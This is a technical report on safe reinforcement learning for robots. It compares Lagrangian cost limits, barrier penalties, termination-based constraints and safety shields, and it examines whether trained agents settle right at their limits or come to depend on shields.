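Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. The robots range from a simple point to the four-legged, 12-joint Doggo. In each 1,000-step episode, they earn reward for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards, which often lie on the way. Hazards don't necessarily slow a robot down, so one that ignores costs can go straight through them.

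With the standard update, costs overshot or oscillated in most of the tasks. In one Doggo task, costs oscillated around all four limits tested, which ranged from 50 to 200, and adding a proportional term damped the oscillations. Raising K_I also damped them, but the penalty weight then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term removed the overshoot and made costs approach the limit more slowly. It acts a little like a warning, since the penalty weight can respond before the average cost reaches the limit. But it responds to changes between rounds of training, and the robot gets no such signal within an episode.

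The improvement hasn't carried over to every setting. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID Lagrangian training and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. With several cost limits at once, *LOCU* (2026) found that the PID method tracked the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller with one that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, so oscillation was still a problem six years after Stooke and colleagues' paper.

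### Where costs finish

Some of the clearest evidence that agents settle at the limit comes from a baseline in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026). The baseline was PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method, trained on six tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Its average cost finished within 5% of the limit on all six. The final cost was 4.82 against a limit of 5 for a running robot, 20.70 against a limit of 20 for reaching goals, and 38.25 against a limit of 40 for pressing buttons. These are averages over five training runs, and some finished slightly above the limit.

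Other experiments with the same family of methods finished far from the limit. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained five standard algorithms on a goal-reaching task with a limit of 25. Four, including PPO-Lagrangian at 55, exceeded the limit with average costs of 47 to 55. The fifth averaged 19 but earned little reward. A possible reason is that Tetteh and Fleming trained each agent for only a million steps, while some of Stooke and colleagues' runs lasted 40 million. An agent stopped early may still be overshooting the limit.

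Costs can also finish far below the limit. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, another Lagrangian method finished with average costs of 2.9 and 1.6 on two walking robots, again under a limit of 25. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a Lagrangian method for robots whose joints are controlled by several agents together finished with an average cost below 1 on six of eight tasks.

A low cost on these tasks, like a low violation rate, doesn't rule out hovering just below the speed threshold. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it moves faster than the threshold and no cost otherwise, so an experimenter would also need to record its speed.

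#### Single episodes

Costs also vary widely between episodes, which an average doesn't show. Tetteh and Fleming therefore ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten most costly, a measure called the *conditional value at risk* at 10%. On three navigation tasks, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. The algorithm that averaged 19 on the goal-reaching task averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

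One policy for a running robot was rather like the two-policy example, with episodes that fell into separate low-cost and high-cost groups. Of its 200 episodes, 85 cost more than 250, ten times the limit. Unlike the agent in the example, its average cost was also over the limit. On a button-pressing task, the costs were more spread out. Li and colleagues suggest that such extreme episodes occur partly because a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger on the following steps.

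*Saute RL* had already reported costs by episode. During training on a car-driving task, PID Lagrangian agents averaged a cost of 13.72, but one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 83.

### Learners that count their own errors

How far an agent stays from a limit also depends on whether it takes its own mistakes into account, as with Q-learning and Sarsa in the cliff-walking task from the last section. The original version, in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, is simple enough to calculate how much reward those mistakes lose. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten squares between them are the cliff. Each ordinary move earns −1, and stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back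 to the start without ending the episode.

The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge and down to the goal, taking 13 moves for a return of −13. But the agent explores by choosing a random direction on one move in ten, so it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off on each square along the edge.

Q-learning leaves these random moves out of its estimates, so it learns the 13-move route along the edge and keeps falling off. Sarsa includes them, so it expects to lose about 2.5 points to falls at each square on the edge, or roughly 25 over the whole route. A detour along the top row takes 17 moves, which adds a penalty of only 4 points, so Sarsa learns a path through the upper part of the grid. During training, Sarsa averaged about −25 per episode and Q-learning about −50, even though Q-learning had found the better route for an agent that never moves at random.

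If the agent moved at random only once in a thousand moves, it would lose about a quarter of a point in total from falls along the edge, so even a small detour would no longer be worthwhile.

Like Sarsa, Stooke and colleagues' method takes the agent's exploration errors into account. It sets the penalty for cost using episodes in which the agent was still exploring, so those errors count towards the limit. Tetteh and Fleming switched off the random variation before testing their agents. That can lower the cost, because the robot no longer strays into hazards by chance, but an agent may also depend on the variation, for example to get unstuck. An agent that was exactly at the limit in training could therefore end up above or below it once exploration stops.

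### Did the designer ask for this?

An agent that uses its whole cost limit can be seen as behaving as intended. The designer accepted an average cost of 25, so an agent that averages 15 gives up reward for safety the designer didn't request. Fan and colleagues treat unused cost as a shortcoming and score algorithms by how close they come to the limit.

That is a fair defence if the designer really cares about the average, as with wear on a machine or a monthly energy bill. It is much weaker if one bad episode can do lasting damage, because an average limit allows any number of safe episodes to pay for a disastrous one. The designer can then set a different limit. In the two-policy example, the agent's best response changes as follows:

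| Limit | Risky episodes | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 50% | 15 | 25 |
| Average cost at most 10 | 20% | 12 | 10 |
| Worst tenth of episodes average at most 25 | 5% | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| At most 2% of episodes cost more than 25 | 2% | 10.2 | 1 |
| No episode costs more than 25 | 0% | 10 | 0 |

The stricter rules make the agent much safer, but in the first four rows it still uses everything its rule allows. In the last row the only alternatives are 0 and 50, so it has no way to use the rest.

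#### Limits on every step

A limit on every step, like the torque limit on a robot arm, stops the agent from offsetting bad steps with good ones, but it doesn't keep the agent away from the limit. Another of Kushwaha and colleagues' examples is a drone that must stay within an altitude corridor. If flying low saves energy, the best permitted policy may be to fly at the minimum altitude all the time.

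One way to train for such limits is to learn a separate penalty multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a network that learns these multipliers can wrongly penalize safe states near hazards. This would create an accidental warning zone.

#### Limits on the worst episodes

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the chance that an episode's cost exceeds a set level, ℓ. Counting violations directly is difficult when they should happen in at most 2% of episodes, because most batches of training data contain very few. They use Cantelli's inequality instead, which bounds the chance of a large excess for any distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a 2% limit it requires

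ℓ − μ ≥ 7σ.

If the limit ℓ is 150 and costs vary with a standard deviation of 10, the average cost can be at most 80. The required margin grows with this variation, which an ordinary cost limit does not account for.

Across three simulated tasks with 30 training runs each, the method finished with between 0.2% and 1.6% of episodes over the level. A standard algorithm that counted violations directly finished between 3% and 6%, above the 2% limit. The extra safety reduced reward. On a task where a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, the new method earned 81 points and the standard algorithm earned 203. Much of the gap below 2% came from using a conservative inequality, which has to hold for every possible distribution, so a tighter bound would probably let the agent move closer to 2%.

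Another approach, used in *Saute RL*, is to show the agent how much of its cost limit is left and penalise it once none remains. On the car-driving task mentioned above, the agent's average cost was 0.22 and at least 99% of episodes had zero cost, with a task score only slightly below that of the PID Lagrangian agents. But when Tetteh and Fleming tried four versions of the idea on a task crowded with hazards, none brought the worst episodes within the limit; showing the agent what is left can't help much if it hasn't found a safe way to finish the task.

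#### A tighter limit in training

The simplest remedy is to train with a lower limit than the real one, as plant operators do with back-off. Tetteh and Fleming kept the real limit at 25 and tried training limits of 10 and 5 on two running robots. For one Lagrangian method, this brought the worst tenth of episodes within the real limit on both robots. For another, it did so on only one robot. They trained each setting only once, so the results show that a lower limit can work but not how reliably.

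Li and colleagues also tried tighter limits on an agent that had learned its costs from people's preferences and underestimated those costs. Its true cost fell, but it traded off reward and safety less well than an agent with a better cost estimate. They add that a designer who has only people's judgements of which episodes are safe may have no numerical limit to tighten.

Stronger pressure failed altogether on the navigation task crowded with hazards. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods, including penalties based on the worst recent episodes. As the pressure increased, the robots' reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130. The running robots could slow down and still earn a good reward, but the navigating robots rarely managed episodes that were both safe and successful. Tightening the limit on this task may produce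 an agent that hardly does the task and still has very high-cost episodes.

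## Does making the approach costly keep agents away from the limit?

A penalty that starts before a limit can keep a trained agent further from it, but often by only a few percent. A warning zone that starts too early can lead to more violations. Researchers have mostly measured how often agents cross a limit or their average cost, not how long they spend just short of the limit.

### Why designers grade their stops

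Robots with many limits often learn nothing from abrupt stops. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, to follow speed commands in simulation. It had more than 60 constraint terms, including torque at each joint, impact force at each foot, and collisions. When any violation immediately cut off all future reward, the robot earned zero reward. They suggest that a robot that can't yet walk is always violating something, so it gets no feedback about which movements are better.

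Their alternative, *Constraints as Terminations*, makes termination a matter of probability. If cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i (zero when it is within the limit), the probability at each step is

δ = max over i of pᵢ × min(cᵢ / mᵢ, 1).

Here mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violation of that limit, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows for it. The simulated robot keeps moving, and δ affects only the learning calculation, which multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ.

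Solo's torque limit is 3 newton metres (Nm). Suppose p is 0.25 and the largest recent violation is 1 Nm. A torque of 3.2 Nm then gives a 5% chance of termination, which lowers the robot's expected future reward by about 5 points if it otherwise expects 100. If the largest recent violation shrinks to 0.4 Nm as the robot improves, the same torque gives a 12.5% chance. The penalty for a given violation therefore grows during training without any change to the settings.

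Chane-Sane and colleagues set p = 1 for hard constraints, such as collisions of the knees or body. For soft constraints, such as torque and joint speed, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore first and learn to comply later. On flat ground, their policies had a mean reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. N-P3O, a method that penalises violations directly, had a mean reward of 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. These figures are averages over four training runs, and Chane-Sane and colleagues built the version of N-P3O they tested.

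Grading the penalties wasn't enough; most of them also had to be capped. In another version, the probability still grew with the violation, but p was 1 for every constraint, and the robot again earned zero.

Even the successful version made the robot avoid part of its task. On a real obstacle course, it often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts. Chane-Sane and colleagues then made following the speed command a constraint too, so standing still also counted as a violation. Success on those stairs rose to 85%, but torque violations there also rose, from 0.3% to 1.8% of the time.

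### Small violations stay cheap

Constraints as Terminations creates a warning zone only if the designer sets the training limit below the limit that matters, because the termination probability is zero right up to the training limit. A joint running at 2.99 Nm, just under the limit, incurs no penalty, and a small excess incurs only a small one. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, explain that the best policy will keep violating a soft constraint whenever the extra reward outweighs the expected loss from termination.

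Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach targets in lunar gravity, with a soft limit of 0.25 m/s on its body speed. Episodes lasted 10 seconds and the furthest targets were 2.5 m away, so the robot had to travel at the limit for the whole episode to reach them. It exceeded the limit 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they left that constraint out of training.

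The same kind of penalty worked far better on knee torque. The robot exceeded the torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.9% when it trained without soft constraints. It never violated a hard constraint in 5,000 test episodes.

A robot can also exploit the formula in two ways. Only the worst violation counts at each step, so a robot that is already over one limit can exceed a second one by a smaller relative amount without losing any more reward. And because training multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, it shrinks penalties along with rewards. If a robot receives a separate penalty of 4 points for using too much power, a violation with δ = 0.25 reduces that penalty to 3 points, and one with δ = 1 removes it. Violations of torque and speed limits tend to use a lot of power, so the formula reduces the power penalty when it should be larger. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore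 give the robot a bonus for low power use instead of a penalty for high use, so a violation can only reduce its total reward.

### Logarithmic barriers

A *barrier penalty* starts before the limit and grows as the agent gets closer. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, adapted the classic version to reinforcement learning under the name *interior-point policy optimisation*. With R(π) and C(π) again standing for a policy's expected total reward and cost, and d for the cost limit, the agent maximises roughly

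R(π) + (1/t) × log(d − C(π)).

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so no finite reward can make reaching the limit worthwhile. The designer chooses t, and a larger t weakens the penalty except very close to the limit.

The slack, d − C(π), is how far the agent's cost stays below the limit. One more unit of cost adds a penalty of 1/(t × slack), and the agent stops where this equals the reward that unit would bring. In the two-policy example from the last section, the limit is 25 and each unit of cost brings 0.2 points of reward, so the slack is 5/t. With t = 1, the agent settles at a cost of 20 and a reward of 14. With t = 10, it settles at a cost of 24.5 and a reward of 14.9, close to the best permitted result of 25 and 15.

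In this example, the agent gives up exactly 1/t of reward, the largest loss that Liu and colleagues' proof allows for a single constraint. In their experiments, a larger t raised both the reward and the quantity being limited. They recommend searching for the t that gives the most reward while still meeting the limit, which removes most of the margin between the agent and the limit.

An agent trained with a barrier can stay well below the limit even when the limit is loose. On a task where a simulated agent collects apples and avoids bombs, Liu and colleagues raised the limit from an average of 0.1 bombs per episode to 1. An agent trained with an older method, *constrained policy optimisation*, rose to about 1 bomb, more than the roughly 0.8 of an untrained agent. The agent trained with the barrier method settled at about 0.25. Both earned almost as much reward as the same learners without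 a limit. But the two methods use different underlying learning algorithms, so the barrier may not explain the whole difference.

This barrier acts on average cost over many episodes, as Lagrangian training does. It doesn't push an agent back as it approaches a particular bomb.

#### Why an unbounded penalty is hard to train with

The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, so training has to start from a policy that already complies, but robots usually start with random movements that don't. The penalty is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimated cost near the limit. With t = 1, the agent in the example settles 5 units below the limit, and overestimating its cost by 0.4 raises the penalty per unit from 0.2 to 0.22. With t = 10, it settles 0.5 below, and the same error raises the penalty per unit from 0.2 to 1. *CSPO* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which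 a larger t approximates a hard limit more closely but makes the gradients near it steeper.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, needed a way around the first problem because their walking robots had more than ten constraints, and random policies broke many of them. Before each update, they set a temporary limit:

temporary limit = max(d, current cost + α × d).

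If d is 25, α is 0.1 and the robot's current cost is 100, the temporary limit is 102.5. When the cost falls to 90, the temporary limit falls to 92.5. The robot is therefore always just inside a temporary limit that moves towards the real one. Kim and colleagues trained six kinds of four-legged robot and one two-legged robot this way.

The moving limit also weakens the barrier near the real limit. With these numbers, it stays 2.5 units above the current cost until the cost falls below 22.5, so the penalty per unit cannot exceed 0.4/t. In the two-policy example, that is enough to hold the agent back if t = 1. If t = 10, the maximum penalty is 0.04, well below the 0.2 points the agent gains per unit of cost, so the agent would cross the real limit.

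### Barriers that stay finite

Another fix is to replace the steepest part of the curve with a straight line. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm until the slack falls to 1/τ², where τ plays the same role as t, and then a line with slope τ. The penalty is therefore defined on both sides of the limit. With τ = 10, for example, the line begins 0.01 units before the limit and adds 10 points of penalty per unit of cost.

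Yang and colleagues call this a *preemptive penalty*. Lagrangian training, by contrast, raises its penalty only after the cost has exceeded the limit. They compared the two methods on four simulated robots that earned reward for moving but incurred costs for exceeding a speed limit. Each robot's cost limit was half the cost incurred by an agent trained without a cost limit. The table gives average final costs over six training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

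| Robot | Cost limit | Preemptive penalty | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239.5 ± 3.3 | 259.8 ± 40.1 |
| Walker2d | 333 | 313.3 ± 18.0 | 295.8 ± 61.1 |
| Ant | 465 | 448.5 ± 8.6 | 466.6 ± 109.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 431.8 ± 15.9 | 515.3 ± 294.2 |

With the preemptive penalty, all four robots finished 4 to 6% below the limit, compared with anywhere from 11% below to 15% above with the Lagrangian method. The preemptive penalty also led to higher average reward on every robot, although the intervals overlap on some. Its clearest benefit was consistency, but the agents still used about 95% of the cost they were allowed.

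It is less clear that starting the penalty early produced the margin. EPO, another method in the comparison, also finished below the limit, at 87 to 96% of it, though methods in its family normally penalise only violations. It earned less reward than the preemptive penalty on all four robots. Yang and colleagues also gave their agents a bonus for exploring cost-reducing actions near the limit, so the table shows the combined effect of the bonus and the barrier.

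### A warning zone on a humanoid robot

Panchal and colleagues' humanoid experiment comes closest to directly testing a warning zone. Their method, DeCap, applies a barrier to the robot's movements at every step instead of to its average cost. The robot, a Unitree G1, has to follow walking commands while staying within limits on joint speed, acceleration, torque and action rate (how quickly its commands to the joints change).

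They start with the ordinary logarithmic barrier and compress it so that it can't exceed 1. Let x be a measured quantity divided by its limit, and let u = (x − 0.7)/0.3 be the position within the warning zone, from 0 at the start to 1 at the limit. The barrier −log(1 − u) then becomes

φ = 1 − (1 − u)^κ,

where κ sets the steepness. The probability of termination has three parts:

- Below 70% of the limit, it is zero.
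- From 70% to 100%, it is p × φ, where p is 0.25 for the legs and waist and 0.5 for the arms.
- Above the limit, it rises from p towards 1, in proportion to the violation divided by a running average of the largest recent ones.

If several joints are in the zone at once, only the highest probability counts. Training uses that probability to scale down future rewards, as in Constraints as Terminations.

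The shape of this penalty is unusual. An ordinary barrier is steepest at the limit, whereas this one is steepest at the start of the warning zone and flat at the limit. For a leg joint with a limit of 10 rad/s, the formula gives these probabilities per step:

| Joint speed | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 rad/s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 rad/s | 13.9% | 17.6% | 22.8% |
| 9 rad/s | 22.2% | 24.1% | 25.0% |
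| 10 rad/s | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

These are heavy penalties for an agent that stays in the zone. If the invented agent from the earlier model has a warning zone starting at 70, with κ = 2 and no noise, its run is worth 7,000 points at 70. At 71, the run is worth only about 2,700, even though the probability of termination is just 1.6% per step. The agent would stay exactly at the warning line, and would do the same if the designer moved the line to 90. A walking robot has more options, because its joints speed up and slow down with every stride. One step at 8 rad/s reduces its future reward by about 14%, which might be worthwhile if it prevents a fall.

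#### With and without the barrier

Panchal and colleagues also trained a version with no penalty below the limit. By their formula, the probability for a leg joint in that version jumps from 0 to 25% at the limit, instead of rising gradually to 25%. The version with the gradual rise moved more smoothly on every measure. Its average leg acceleration was 14.1 rad/s², down from 17.1, and its average arm speed was 0.16 rad/s, down from 0.32. Other differences, such as a fall in arm acceleration from 4.0 to 3.8 rad/s², were small compared with the variation between runs.

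Panchal and colleagues conclude that the barrier pushes the robot's actions into the interior of the permitted range. The average joint speeds are consistent with that, but they are a poor guide to behaviour near the limit because they are so far below it. The legs averaged about 0.75 rad/s with the barrier and 0.79 without it, and the warning zone began at 7 rad/s. Measuring hovering would require knowing how often the fastest joints went above 7 rad/s and how long they stayed there. The published traces of joint speed show the arms staying within their limit for a whole run, but the paper doesn't report how many steps joints spent in the warning zone. The training program already calculates x for every joint at every step, so this count would be easy to add.

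The table of violations also omits the version without the barrier. The nearest substitute is ordinary Constraints as Terminations, which Panchal and colleagues trained with the leg limits applied to the whole body. Only the leg results can be compared fairly, because both methods had the same limits there. Leg action rates were excessive on 0.13% of steps with the barrier, compared with 0.25% under ordinary Constraints as Terminations. For leg acceleration, the shares were 0.16% and 0.18%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

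The bounded barrier did much better than an unbounded one. With the unbounded barrier, in Panchal and colleagues' version of interior-point policy optimisation, the legs exceeded the acceleration limit on 3.2% of steps and the robot followed its commands less well.

#### Moving the start of the zone

Panchal and colleagues then varied where the zone began and how steeply the penalty rose. The violation columns show the percentage of steps on which at least one joint exceeded its acceleration limit. Tracking error is the average gap between commanded and actual walking speed, and task return is the reward for following the commands.

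| Zone starts at | κ | Arm violations | Leg violations | Tracking error | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of limit | 2 | 0.16% | 0.19% | 0.30 m/s | 37.20 |
| 70% of limit | 2 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.30 m/s | 35.00 |
| 50% of limit | 2 | 3.50% | 1.13% | 0.40 m/s | 27.45 |
| 70% of limit | 3 | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.35 m/s | 34.95 |
| 70% of limit | 6 | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.38 m/s | 34.50 |

Starting the zone at 90% instead of 70% led to slightly more violations and about 6% more task return. A robot trained with only a mild smoothness penalty and no limits had a return of 39.02, so the later start recovered about half of the return lost to the limits. This is consistent with the robot using the extra room before the later warning line. But the figures would be the same whether the robot hovered just below 90% or moved faster in general.

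Starting at 50% made the robot worse at everything, with 35 times as many arm violations as starting at 70%. Panchal and colleagues report that the termination probability rose immediately and training collapsed. The leg limits were already close to ordinary walking speeds, so half the limit was probably well within normal walking. The robot would then have been penalized heavily for almost any useful movement, much like Solo when every violation ended its rewards.

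A designer who wants more safety therefore can't simply start the warning earlier. The three starting points don't show where between 50% and 70% the problem begins, and that point would probably differ for a robot whose limits were far above its normal speeds. These results all come from one type of robot in one laboratory.

#### Making the penalty steeper

Raising κ from 2 to 3 cut leg violations from 0.16% to 0.03% of steps and arm violations from 0.10% to 0.05%. The robot followed its commands less accurately, with an average error of 0.35 m/s instead of 0.30, though its task return hardly changed. Raising κ to 6 reduced acceleration violations almost no further and increased the error to 0.38 m/s.

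With κ = 6, a leg joint at 8 rad/s incurs a penalty of 22.8 percentage points, out of a maximum of 25. Panchal and colleagues explain that the penalty is then nearly the same for a joint deep in the zone as for one at the limit. This resembles the fixed penalty in the earlier model, which gave the agent a strong reason to stay below the warning line but little reason to turn back after crossing it. A steeper start may therefore reduce the number of entries into the zone while making each one harder to correct, but only a record of entries and exits could confirm this.

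### On real robots

Panchal and colleagues also ran their policy on a real G1, where its arms moved much more smoothly than under Constraints as Terminations. The average action rate was 0.10 rad/s instead of 0.27 for the arms, and 1.03 instead of 1.10 for the legs. DeCap also set much tighter limits on the arms, and the version without the barrier wasn't tested on the robot, so the warning zone may have contributed little to the improvement.

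A penalty on the approach also protects only the quantities the designer includes. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo et al., 2024), a follow-up with Solo-12, used Constraints as Terminations to train the robot to climb, leap and crawl using a camera. In simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limits less than 4% of the time on most courses, counting only successful runs. The real robot climbed a 40 cm step, one and a half times its own height, and stayed within its motor limits. But it was probably reaching its batteries' limit on electrical current, which the team had left out of both the simulation and the constraints, and the repeated overloads probably damaged the batteries.

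## What happens when a shield steps in just before the limit?

A shield can keep an agent within its limits while it is on. But agents trained with a shield often operate right at the point where it steps in, and some fail when it is removed. Penalizing the agent for interventions can prevent this if the penalty is large enough.

### How a shield works

A shield, also called a safety filter or run time assurance, has to act while the agent can still recover, which may be well before it breaks a limit. It therefore uses a *safe set* of states from which recovery is always possible. For the earlier car, which needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, the safe set at that speed includes only positions at least 40 m from the obstacle. When random disturbances make it impossible to guarantee recovery, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, include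 a state if some policy has a high probability of avoiding failure from there for a set number of steps.

At each step, the agent proposes an action and the shield predicts where it would lead. Suppose the shield checks the car every half second. At 55 m from the obstacle, the agent proposes to hold 20 m/s, which would bring the car to 45 m. It could still stop from there, so the shield lets the action through. At 45 m, the agent proposes the same action. That would bring the car to 35 m, too close to stop, so the shield replaces the action with full braking.

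Designers can define the safe set with a formula, such as the stopping distance, or use simulation to check whether a backup controller could recover. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) used simulation for a pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The shield simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps under the backup controller, and blocked the action if the simulated pendulum ever broke the limit.

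Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shields used a simplified, finite-state model of the task, and either removed unsafe actions from the agent's options or replaced an unsafe choice. Switching to a trusted backup is an older idea, and engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described one version, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s.

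#### Switching or correcting

A Simplex shield leaves the agent alone until the last moment, then hands control to the backup. Another kind of shield makes the smallest change to the agent's action that keeps the system safe. It usually relies on a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Barrier penalties in the last section changed the agent's reward, but a control barrier function restricts its actions. A common version of the rule is

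h at the next step ≥ (1 − α) × h now,

where α is the largest share of the remaining margin that the agent may use up in one step.

For the car, h could be its distance from the obstacle minus its stopping distance. With α = 0.2, the shield starts to correct a car holding 20 m/s once it is less than 90 m away. At 80 m, the margin is 40 m. Holding speed for half a second would use up 10 m of it, but the rule allows only 8 m, so the shield brakes at about 1 metre per second squared, a fifth of full braking. These early corrections are a soft warning that acts on the car directly. The switching shield does nothing until the car is less than 50 m away.

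### Do agents come to depend on the shield?

Hamilton and colleagues ran an early controlled test of this question. They trained 880 agents in 88 set-ups, with ten random seeds each. A seed fixes the random numbers used in training, so agents that share a set-up differ only by chance. Some agents trained with a shield and others without one, and some of the shielded agents received a small penalty for each step on which the shield intervened. After training, the researchers tested every agent both with and without the shield.

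The three tasks are balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another craft and must come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with a shield but no penalty for triggering it succeeded 92% of the time when tested with the shield and 34% without it. Agents penalized during training for triggering the shield succeeded 73% of the time with it and 46% without it. These agents used PPO, a common learning algorithm, and a switching shield that simulated its backup controller.

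In three dimensions, the charged agents did about as well with the same kind of shield (89%) as without it (92%). The uncharged agents did poorly both with the shield (50%) and without it (44%). In the pendulum task, both groups succeeded every time with or without the shield.

The type of shield also mattered. The table shows success rates for PPO agents in two-dimensional docking, first with the shield on, then with it off.

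| Shield | Trained without a charge | Trained with a charge |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to backup, simulated safe set | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% |
| Switches to backup, safe set from a formula | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% |
| Smallest correction, simulated safe set | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% |
| Smallest correction, safe set from a formula | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% |

When agents weren't penalized for relying on a shield, they relied most on the shields that made the smallest corrections, possibly because small corrections hardly slowed them down.

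Success rates can hide an agent's dependence on the shield, because a spacecraft can exceed the speed limit for most of the way and still dock. The unpenalized agents in the second row succeeded about as often without the shield as with it, but without it they exceeded the limit on about two-thirds of their steps. The penalized agents in that row almost never exceeded it.

The number of interventions isn't a reliable measure of how much an agent depends on its shield. Hamilton and colleagues tested agents that had trained without a shield but with a penalty for speeding. A formula-based shield designed to make the smallest correction needed intervened about 135 times per episode, but the agents hardly needed it. They succeeded 68% of the time with the shield and 69% without it, and without it they exceeded the speed limit on only about one step per episode.

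#### Did the shield cause the dependence?

A drop in success when the shield is removed doesn't prove that training with the shield caused it. Hamilton and colleagues write that only agents trained with a shield can become dependent on it. But in two-dimensional docking, agents trained with neither a shield nor a speeding penalty showed a similar drop, from 73% success with the simulated-backup shield to 27% without it. Their training gave them no reason to learn the speed limit, and the shield made up for that during the test.

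The agents trained with a shield that carried no penalty had no reason to learn to slow down either, because the shield always slowed them down. Agents trained without a shield did learn to slow down when they lost at least 0.1 points for every step of speeding. They succeeded 91% of the time with the shield and 93% without it.

The penalty for using the shield was much smaller, at 0.001 points per step. The penalized agents triggered the simulated-backup shield on about 108 steps per episode, which lost them only about 0.11 points out of a total near 2. They also had a reason to approach quickly, because the training discounted future reward so heavily that reward arriving 61 steps sooner was worth twice as much.

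The speeding penalty may also explain why the charged agents did better in three dimensions. Uncharged agents in three dimensions averaged about −33 points in tests, so they must often have exceeded the speed limit even with the shield on. In two dimensions they averaged about 2 points, so they can have received almost no speeding penalties. If the charged agents' training included the speeding penalty as well as the charge, as the published reward table suggests, agents in three dimensions had a much stronger reason to slow down on their own.

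Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the shield's action in the training data instead of the agent's proposed action, hoping to teach the agent the correct action. This worked badly with PPO. In the pendulum task, the shield had to intervene about 28 times in each 200-step episode, and without the shield the pendulum stayed within its limit for only 65 steps on average. Elsewhere they found less dependence on the shield with SAC, another common learning algorithm, than with PPO. However, SAC agents rarely docked successfully in any set-up, so their success rates are weak evidence about dependence.

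### Leaning on a shield as hovering

A last-moment shield intervenes only when the agent is about to leave the safe set, so an agent that triggers it often spends much of its time at the edge of that set. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without a speeding penalty took about 480 steps per episode, and the shield intervened on 28% of those steps. Agents trained with the penalty took about 710 steps and triggered the shield less than once per episode. The agents trained without the penalty approached faster and left much of the slowing down to the shield.

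With a shield, an agent can drive safely without learning to brake. If the agent in the car example always proposes to hold its speed, the shield brakes whenever necessary and the car stops right at the obstacle. Without the shield, the same agent hits the obstacle at full speed.

The invented agent from earlier in the report shows why training allows this. It earns x points per step at level x, and its run ends above 100. If there is no noise and a shield reduces any proposal above 95 to 95, the run never ends and the agent earns 95 points per step whether it proposes 95 or 110. Training therefore gives it no reason to prefer 95. The risk of a stop and the charge, which balanced the extra reward in the earlier rule for where an agent settles, are both gone, so only the shield limits the agent's level. Without the shield, proposing 110 ends the run immediately.

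#### Why the random seed matters

The agent's proposals beyond the shield's threshold may therefore depend on chance details of training, such as its starting weights and the situations it happened to explore. Hamilton and colleagues report that even in the set-ups where some agents became dependent on the shield, others did not, and that the outcome varied with the random seed.

The researchers' published success rates don't show how many agents were affected. A 34% success rate could mean that all ten agents succeeded about a third of the time, or that three or four nearly always succeeded and the rest nearly always failed. The researchers cite the large standard deviations as evidence that the agents differed. But when each result is either a success or a failure, an average of 34% always gives a standard deviation of about 0.47, the figure they report, whether or not the agents differ.

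If dependence does vary by seed, testing one agent is weak evidence about the next one trained the same way. Suppose three in ten seeds produce a dependent agent. A designer who trains and tests a single agent has a 70% chance of seeing no problem. Retraining with a new seed could then produce a dependent agent, even with the same shield, task and reward.

### How large a charge is needed?

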